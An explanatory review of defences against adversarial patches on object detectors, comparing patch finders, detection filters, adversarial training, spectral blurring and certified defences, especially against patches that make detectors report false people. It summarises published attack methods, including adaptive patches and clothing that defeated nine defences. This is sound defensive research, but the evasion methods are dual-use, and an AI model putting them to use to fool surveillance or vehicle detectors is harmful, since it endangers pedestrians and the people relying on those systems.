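Some defences find and erase the patch before the detector processes the image, some discard suspicious detections afterwards, and others retrain the detector so that patches stop working. Researchers have built nearly all of them against hiding attacks, which use a patch to stop the detector from finding a real person. The usual test measures whether the detector still finds a person carrying a patch, so a defence that passes may still allow the detector to report people who are not there.

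### Finding the patch

Braunegg and colleagues trained a detector to find patches as well as ordinary objects. Photographing enough printed patches for training would have cost too much, so they pasted digital ones onto COCO photographs at random positions, sizes and angles. They then tested the detector on the *APRICOT* test photographs, which show 54 printed patches, none of them made to attack the model they had adapted. It found 98% of the patches, with an average precision of 0.943, counting a box as correct if its IoU with the patch was at least 0.5.

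As a control, they trained the same model on patches of random noise, which contain no attack, and it scored 0.936. The finder may therefore have learned to look for bright, busy rectangles and discs rather than anything specific to an attack. Its most confident false alarms were mostly colourful, highly textured objects, which fits that explanation.

The adversarial pattern did matter when the model learned to find only patches. Its average precision was 0.739 after training on adversarial patches and 0.478 after training on noise. Braunegg and colleagues suggest that also learning about ordinary objects reduces the model's false alarms. However, every test photograph contained a patch, so the scores don't measure how often the model would raise a false alarm where there is no patch.

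A patch finder that relies on colour and texture does not need examples of the latest attack, but it may miss a patch in natural colours. It would probably also miss an ordinary photograph of a person, which can cause the same false detection. To reject a photograph, a system needs something like the depth and context checks that Nassi and colleagues built for projected road signs.

Braunegg and colleagues also tried to detect patches with a model that had not been trained on any. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, on small windows cut from ordinary photographs. It should reconstruct familiar textures well and unfamiliar ones badly. The reconstruction error effectively distinguished windows on a patch from other windows, but foliage also produced large errors and caused false alarms. A second method, which measured how unusual the compressed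 version of each window was, worked poorly, apparently because compression had discarded the useful detail.

### Judging the detection

A system can also examine the detector's output without altering the image. Braunegg and colleagues collected 4,428 detections from the *APRICOT* test photographs, 273 of them caused by patches, and scored each in two ways. The first score compared the detector's internal features for the object with its features for the same class in ordinary photographs. For the second, they repeated the classification several times with a random half of the values in a late layer switched off, and measured how much the result varied.

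Both scores helped separate the patches' detections from the rest, but combining them was only slightly better than using the variation alone. Braunegg and colleagues think the variation works because the detector often assigns patches a class other than the intended one, which suggests that it was close to assigning a different label. If so, the method may be weakest against a patch that the detector reports as a person with high confidence. They could not check this class by class because only four classes had at least ten false detections.

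If a system discarded every suspicious detection, a person could hide from it by carrying a patch that makes their own detection look suspicious. Erasing the patch and running the detector again is safer, because most of the person's body remains in the image.

### Nine defences against a false person

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* contains one of the few published measurements of a patch designed to be detected as a person. The researchers reproduced the creation attack of Zhao and colleagues with "person" as the target and YOLOv2 as the detector. They pasted the patch into Inria photographs without people and ran six detectors on them, first without defences and then with each of nine. In the dataset they built for these tests, such patches are 30 to 80 pixels long in 416-by-416-pixel images.

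Attack success was measured by average precision for the person class. The patch was evidently treated as the person to be found, so a higher figure means a more successful attack. Without a defence, the figure was 35.4% on YOLOv2, 23.4% on YOLOv3, 12.9% on YOLOv4 and 10.6% on Faster R-CNN, but the patch hardly transferred to SSD (3.0%) or Mask R-CNN (1.8%).

The table gives average precision (%) with each defence. Lower is better in the two columns for false people. The next column gives the average over eleven detectors for real people carrying hiding patches, and the last gives the same average for photographs without patches. Higher is better in both.

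| Defence | What it looks for | False people, YOLOv2 | False people, SSD | Real people with hiding patches | Real people, no patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.4 | 3.0 | 30.7 | 92.7 |
| SAC | Regions like the patches it was trained on | 18.2 | 7.0 | 60.9 | 92.7 |
| PAD | Regions that do not fit their surroundings | 0.0 | 0.0 | 76.1 | 91.4 |
| Ad-YOLO | Patches, as an extra object class | 35.1 | 4.7 | 63.1 | 92.7 |
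| NAPGuard | Patches, including natural-looking ones | 1.0 | 0.7 | 75.9 | 92.7 |
| DIFFender | Patches, using an image generator | 6.7 | 12.6 | 56.2 | 86.6 |
| NutNet | Blocks that an autoencoder reconstructs badly | 0.0 | 0.0 | 76.5 | 89.4 |
| LGS | Steep changes between neighbouring pixels | 3.1 | 1.5 | 71.6 | 86.6 |
| Zmask | Unusually strong signals inside the network | 6.5 | 12.0 | 56.7 | 91.0 |
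| Jedi | Regions with very varied pixel values | 19.3 | 3.2 | 58.9 | 87.9 |

PAD and NutNet reduced false people to zero on all six detectors, and NAPGuard nearly did. These three defences also worked best against patches that hide real people, which supports the researchers' view that a defence's success depends little on the attacker's goal. This is plausible for defences that erase the patch, because erasing it removes both the evidence for a false person and whatever was suppressing a real one. Stopping false detections may even require less thorough erasing than stopping hiding. When Yang and colleagues cut away half of a patch that a detector had reported as a face, the false detections nearly disappeared.

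Ad-YOLO is the exception because it helped against patches that hide people but barely reduced false person detections. It finds patches with a version of YOLOv2 that has an extra class for them and can still report pedestrians. According to the researchers, this model reported the patch that creates false people as a person instead of a patch, so Ad-YOLO never erased it. A patch finder that also recognises people can therefore fail for the same reason as the detector it protects.

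The researchers write that only Ad-YOLO increased false person detections, but their results for SSD also show increases with SAC, DIFFender, Zmask and Jedi. SSD reported few false people to begin with, so small changes are proportionally larger. Even so, DIFFender and Zmask raised its false detections about fourfold, and the paper does not explain why.

The zeros for PAD and NutNet should also be read with some caution. The photographs contained no people, so a defence that blacked out the whole image would have scored zero too. Without patches, PAD lowered average precision on real people by only 1.3 percentage points and NutNet by 3.3, which is somewhat reassuring.

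*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* reports, however, that PAD did worse than many other defences in a physical test, because it tended to mistake people for patches and erase them. The researchers used a phone to photograph 30 printed hiding patches from three to nine metres away, under varied light and from different angles. PAD also took about 30 seconds per image, compared with 71 milliseconds for NutNet, so it could not run on live video.

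How accurately a defence located patches did not predict how well it stopped attacks. NAPGuard outlined patches most accurately, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, which outlined them with only average accuracy. A developer who chooses a patch finder by its average precision on patches, the measure reported for *APRICOT*, may therefore miss the best defence.

### New patches and disguised patches

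Patch finders can fail on patches unlike those in their training data. On one rectangular hiding patch, NAPGuard had 52.2% average precision for people. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* reports that retraining NAPGuard on *APRICOT* lowered this to 43.9%, while retraining it on the paper's own collection raised it to 73.2%. Both training sets excluded that patch. The researchers credit the improvement to the greater variety of patches in their collection, which has 94 types. *APRICOT* has 60, but Braunegg and colleagues made them all with the same method.

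Disguised patches are also difficult to find. With a hiding patch that looked like a dog, average precision was 73.5% without a defence. SAC left it unchanged, and NutNet raised it to 80.5%. The dog patch was a weak attack, so the defences had less precision to restore. But a creation patch disguised as abstract art or a flower, like the camellia of Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues, might also escape a defence trained to find garish squares.

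*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* concludes that patch finders miss natural-looking patches because these patches are unlike the finders' training examples. Many researchers had attributed the misses to a lack of fine, high-contrast detail, but the paper found little difference in such detail between natural-looking patches and others. Their overall statistics differed more. If this explanation is right, developers could train a finder to catch disguised creation patches by including some in its training data.

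### Training the detector on attacks

Adversarial training adds attacks to the training photographs and keeps the correct labels, so that the detector learns to ignore them. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, trained detectors this way to resist both patches and patterned clothing. In slightly simplified notation, the aim is

θ̂ = arg min_θ 𝔼ₓ [ max_δ *L*( *f*_θ(*x* + δ), *y* ) ]

Here *x* is a training photograph, *y* its correct boxes, θ the detector's weights and δ the attacker's change to the image. The inner part finds the change that increases the detector's loss most, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. The program alternates between them and reuses its gradient calculations, so training takes about as much computation as usual.

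PBCAT changes images in two ways. First, it adds a patch at a random position inside about half of the boxes around real objects. It divides each patch into 64 small squares and keeps only the half with the largest gradients, because changes there affect the loss most. Second, it adds faint noise to the whole image, limited to 4 steps on the 0-to-255 colour scale.

Most of the improvement came from the faint noise. On people carrying the KU Leuven type of hiding patch, Faster R-CNN's average precision was 37.3% without adversarial training and 35.4% after training on patches alone. Adding the noise raised it to 72.8%, and choosing the squares by gradient raised it to 77.6%. On photographs without an attack, average precision fell only from 96.2% to 95.4%. Under the same patch attack, PBCAT raised the average precision of DN-DETR, a transformer detector, from 2.4% to 56.3%.

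Li and colleagues tested PBCAT only against attacks that hide people, so it is unclear whether it also protects against false detections. The faint noise added during training might help, because it covers the background as well as the objects. As *TOG* demonstrated, changing an image to increase the ordinary detection loss can create false boxes, and training on such images would teach the detector not to report them.

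The training patches might make false detections more likely. They always lie on a real object, so the detector never learns that a patch on a bare wall should produce no box. Li and colleagues randomise the patch's position within the box so that the detector cannot use it to locate the box's edges, but the detector could still learn that a patch means an object is present. Developers could train against false detections, without changing the formula, by pasting patches optimised to be detected as people onto empty backgrounds and keeping the label "no object".

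The adversarial training in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* also addresses only hiding.

### Blurring strong patterns

Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, combined adversarial training with a filter that blurs unusually strong patterns. The filter, called ASD, converts the image to greyscale and compares the brightness of the pixels in each block of four. If *a* and *b* are the top two pixels and *c* and *d* the bottom two, it calculates

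- ½(*b* + *d* − *a* − *c*), the difference between right and left
- ½(*c* + *d* − *a* − *b*), the difference between bottom and top
- ½(*a* + *d* − *b* − *c*), the difference between the diagonals.

The strength of the pattern is the square root of the sum of their squares. If brightness is measured from 0 to 1, a checkerboard block with values of 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2 has a strength of 0.6. A block of plain wall with values of 0.50, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50 has a strength of about 0.02. ASD averages the strengths of neighbouring blocks and blurs any region above 0.17. It then repeats the calculation on a half-size copy of the image, and again on smaller copies, to find coarser patterns.

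An attacker can avoid the ASD filter with a low-contrast pattern. When Zhang and colleagues restricted the hiding patch's brightness to a range of 0.17, average precision with ASD alone was 58.8%. Adversarial training against faint noise defends against such patterns, because a pattern too weak for ASD to blur has to rely on small changes to the image. With both defences, average precision was at least 88.0% against all three attacks designed to defeat ASD, compared with 55.5% for adversarial training alone.

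ASD's final step would probably keep false person detections. The program runs the detector on four versions of the image, one of them unblurred, and merges all the boxes the detector reports. It merges them because heavy blurring can erase a real person who may still be visible in another version. But the merging also keeps any false person detected in the unblurred version, so only the adversarial training would then protect against a creation patch.

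A simpler version of ASD that uses a single blurred image should be better suited to creation attacks. In the hiding test, its average precision was 78.9%, about nine points lower than the full version's. However, it added less than one millisecond to the detector's 22.5 milliseconds per image, while the full version raised the total to 56.8 milliseconds.

Zhang and colleagues also tested ASD against patches that add a false label, but on an image classifier instead of a detector. The patches covered 10% of the picture and, like the toaster sticker of Brown and colleagues, were meant to make the classifier report a chosen class, such as "umbrella" or "teddy bear". With adversarial training alone, the attack failed in 16% to 76% of pictures, depending on the class. Adding ASD raised this to between 79% and nearly 100%. Blurring can therefore defeat a patch designed to be reported as a particular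 object, at least when the program does not go back to the unblurred image.

### What a guarantee covers

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no patch within stated limits can defeat it. The two best-known examples for detectors, DetectorGuard (2021) and ObjectSeeker (2023), both address hiding attacks, in which a patch keeps the detector from finding a real person. Their guarantees don't rule out false person detections.

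The conflict between the two goals is easiest to see in a defence that covers parts of the image, such as ObjectSeeker, which tries many possible patch positions in turn and so does not need to know where the patch is. Suppose a system makes ten copies of an image, each with a different part covered, and the whole patch is covered in one of them. If the patch was hiding a real person, the detector may find that person only in that copy, so the system has to accept a person who appears in any of the ten.

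A creation patch is visible in the other nine copies, so the same rule accepts the false person. Accepting only people who appear in all ten copies would remove the false person, because one copy does not show the patch. However, it would also remove any real person hidden by one of the covered areas. Such a rule could guarantee against false people only by missing real people who are small or distant.

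Certified defences also performed worse than the best uncertified ones in ordinary tests with patches meant to hide people. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* reports that, when each person carried one patch, YOLOv3's average precision was 68.5% with DetectorGuard and 69.2% with ObjectSeeker, both certified, compared with 87.4% with the uncertified NutNet and 32.2% without a defence. ObjectSeeker's guarantee holds only up to a set number and size of patches, so it does not cover an attacker who puts up more posters than that. The computation it needs also grows exponentially with the number of patches.

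### Attackers who know the defence

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how the defence works and optimises the patch to defeat both the defence and the detector. For a patch finder, this usually means adding a loss term that penalises the patch when the finder detects it. The creation test of the nine defences used a patch optimised against an undefended YOLOv2, so its zeros do not show how well PAD or NutNet would work against an adaptive attack.

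Adaptive hiding attacks have weakened many defences. In the same evaluation, they easily bypassed SAC, and making the patch smoother helped it evade LGS, which looks for sharp changes. PAD resisted best, but this may partly be because the attack on it was indirect and weaker. The researchers could not compute gradients through the model PAD uses to divide the image into regions, so they made the patch blend into its surroundings instead.

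Li and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on ten defences that do not use adversarial training, including ones that filter the image or the detector's internal signals. The best of them kept average precision at 64.4% against the KU Leuven type of patch, and NAPGuard kept it at 47.0%. None kept average precision above 6% against patterns covering a person's clothes, whereas PBCAT, which does use adversarial training, kept it at 56% to 60%.

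In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) made a shirt and trousers to defeat nine defences at once. They optimised the pattern jointly against several defended detectors, printed it on cloth and filmed two people turning around in the clothes. They counted the wearer as hidden in a frame if Faster R-CNN produced no person box that both scored above 0.5 and overlapped the wearer with an IoU above 0.5. The clothes hid the wearer in 96% of frames when the detector had no defence, and in at least 64% with each of the nine defences.

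Zhang and colleagues showed that a larger patch can be enough to defeat FNC, a defence that limits unusually strong signals inside the network. With patches of the usual size, FNC kept average precision above 53%, compared with 37% for an undefended detector. That advantage disappeared when they made the patch 1.5 times as wide and optimised it against FNC. This may matter for false person detections because a poster on a wall, unlike a patch that someone carries, doesn't have to fit on a body.

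None of these teams ran an adaptive attack that creates a false person, which could be harder or easier than hiding a real one. The patch must still make the detector report a person after the defence has processed the image, which limits how much an attacker can weaken the pattern. But an attacker can also start from a photograph of a person, which already has natural colours and textures, and change it only as much as needed to trigger a detection.

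### The cost of caution

Raising the confidence threshold is the simplest way to reduce false detections, but it works poorly against a strong patch. A higher threshold first removes the people with the lowest scores, who are likely to be distant, partly hidden or badly lit. A creation patch may score higher than they do, just as Brown and colleagues' sticker outperformed a picture of a real toaster. The detector could therefore miss many real people before it stopped reporting the false one.

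Filtering the image can also make detectors less accurate on photographs without patches, and some detectors lose much more than the average. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* reports that DIFFender lowered the average precision of one transformer detector from 92.2% to 76.3%, and that NutNet lowered YOLOv7's from 95.6% to 87.2%. SAC and NAPGuard barely reduced average precision, because they rarely mistook part of an ordinary picture for a patch.

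Because attacks are rare, even a filter with a small error rate can discard many more ordinary detections than ones caused by patches. Suppose a filter catches 90% of the detections that patches cause and wrongly discards 5% of the others. On the 4,428 *APRICOT* detections, it would remove about 246 of the 273 false ones and about 208 of the rest. On a street where a patch causes one detection in 10,000, it would discard about 500 ordinary detections for each one caused by a patch.

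How much delay and error is acceptable in a defense depends on what the system does next. A surveillance system can flag a suspicious detection for a guard to check, which takes a few seconds and doesn't remove any real person from the results. A car has to decide immediately, and if it wrongly discards the detection of a real pedestrian, that person may be standing in front of it.
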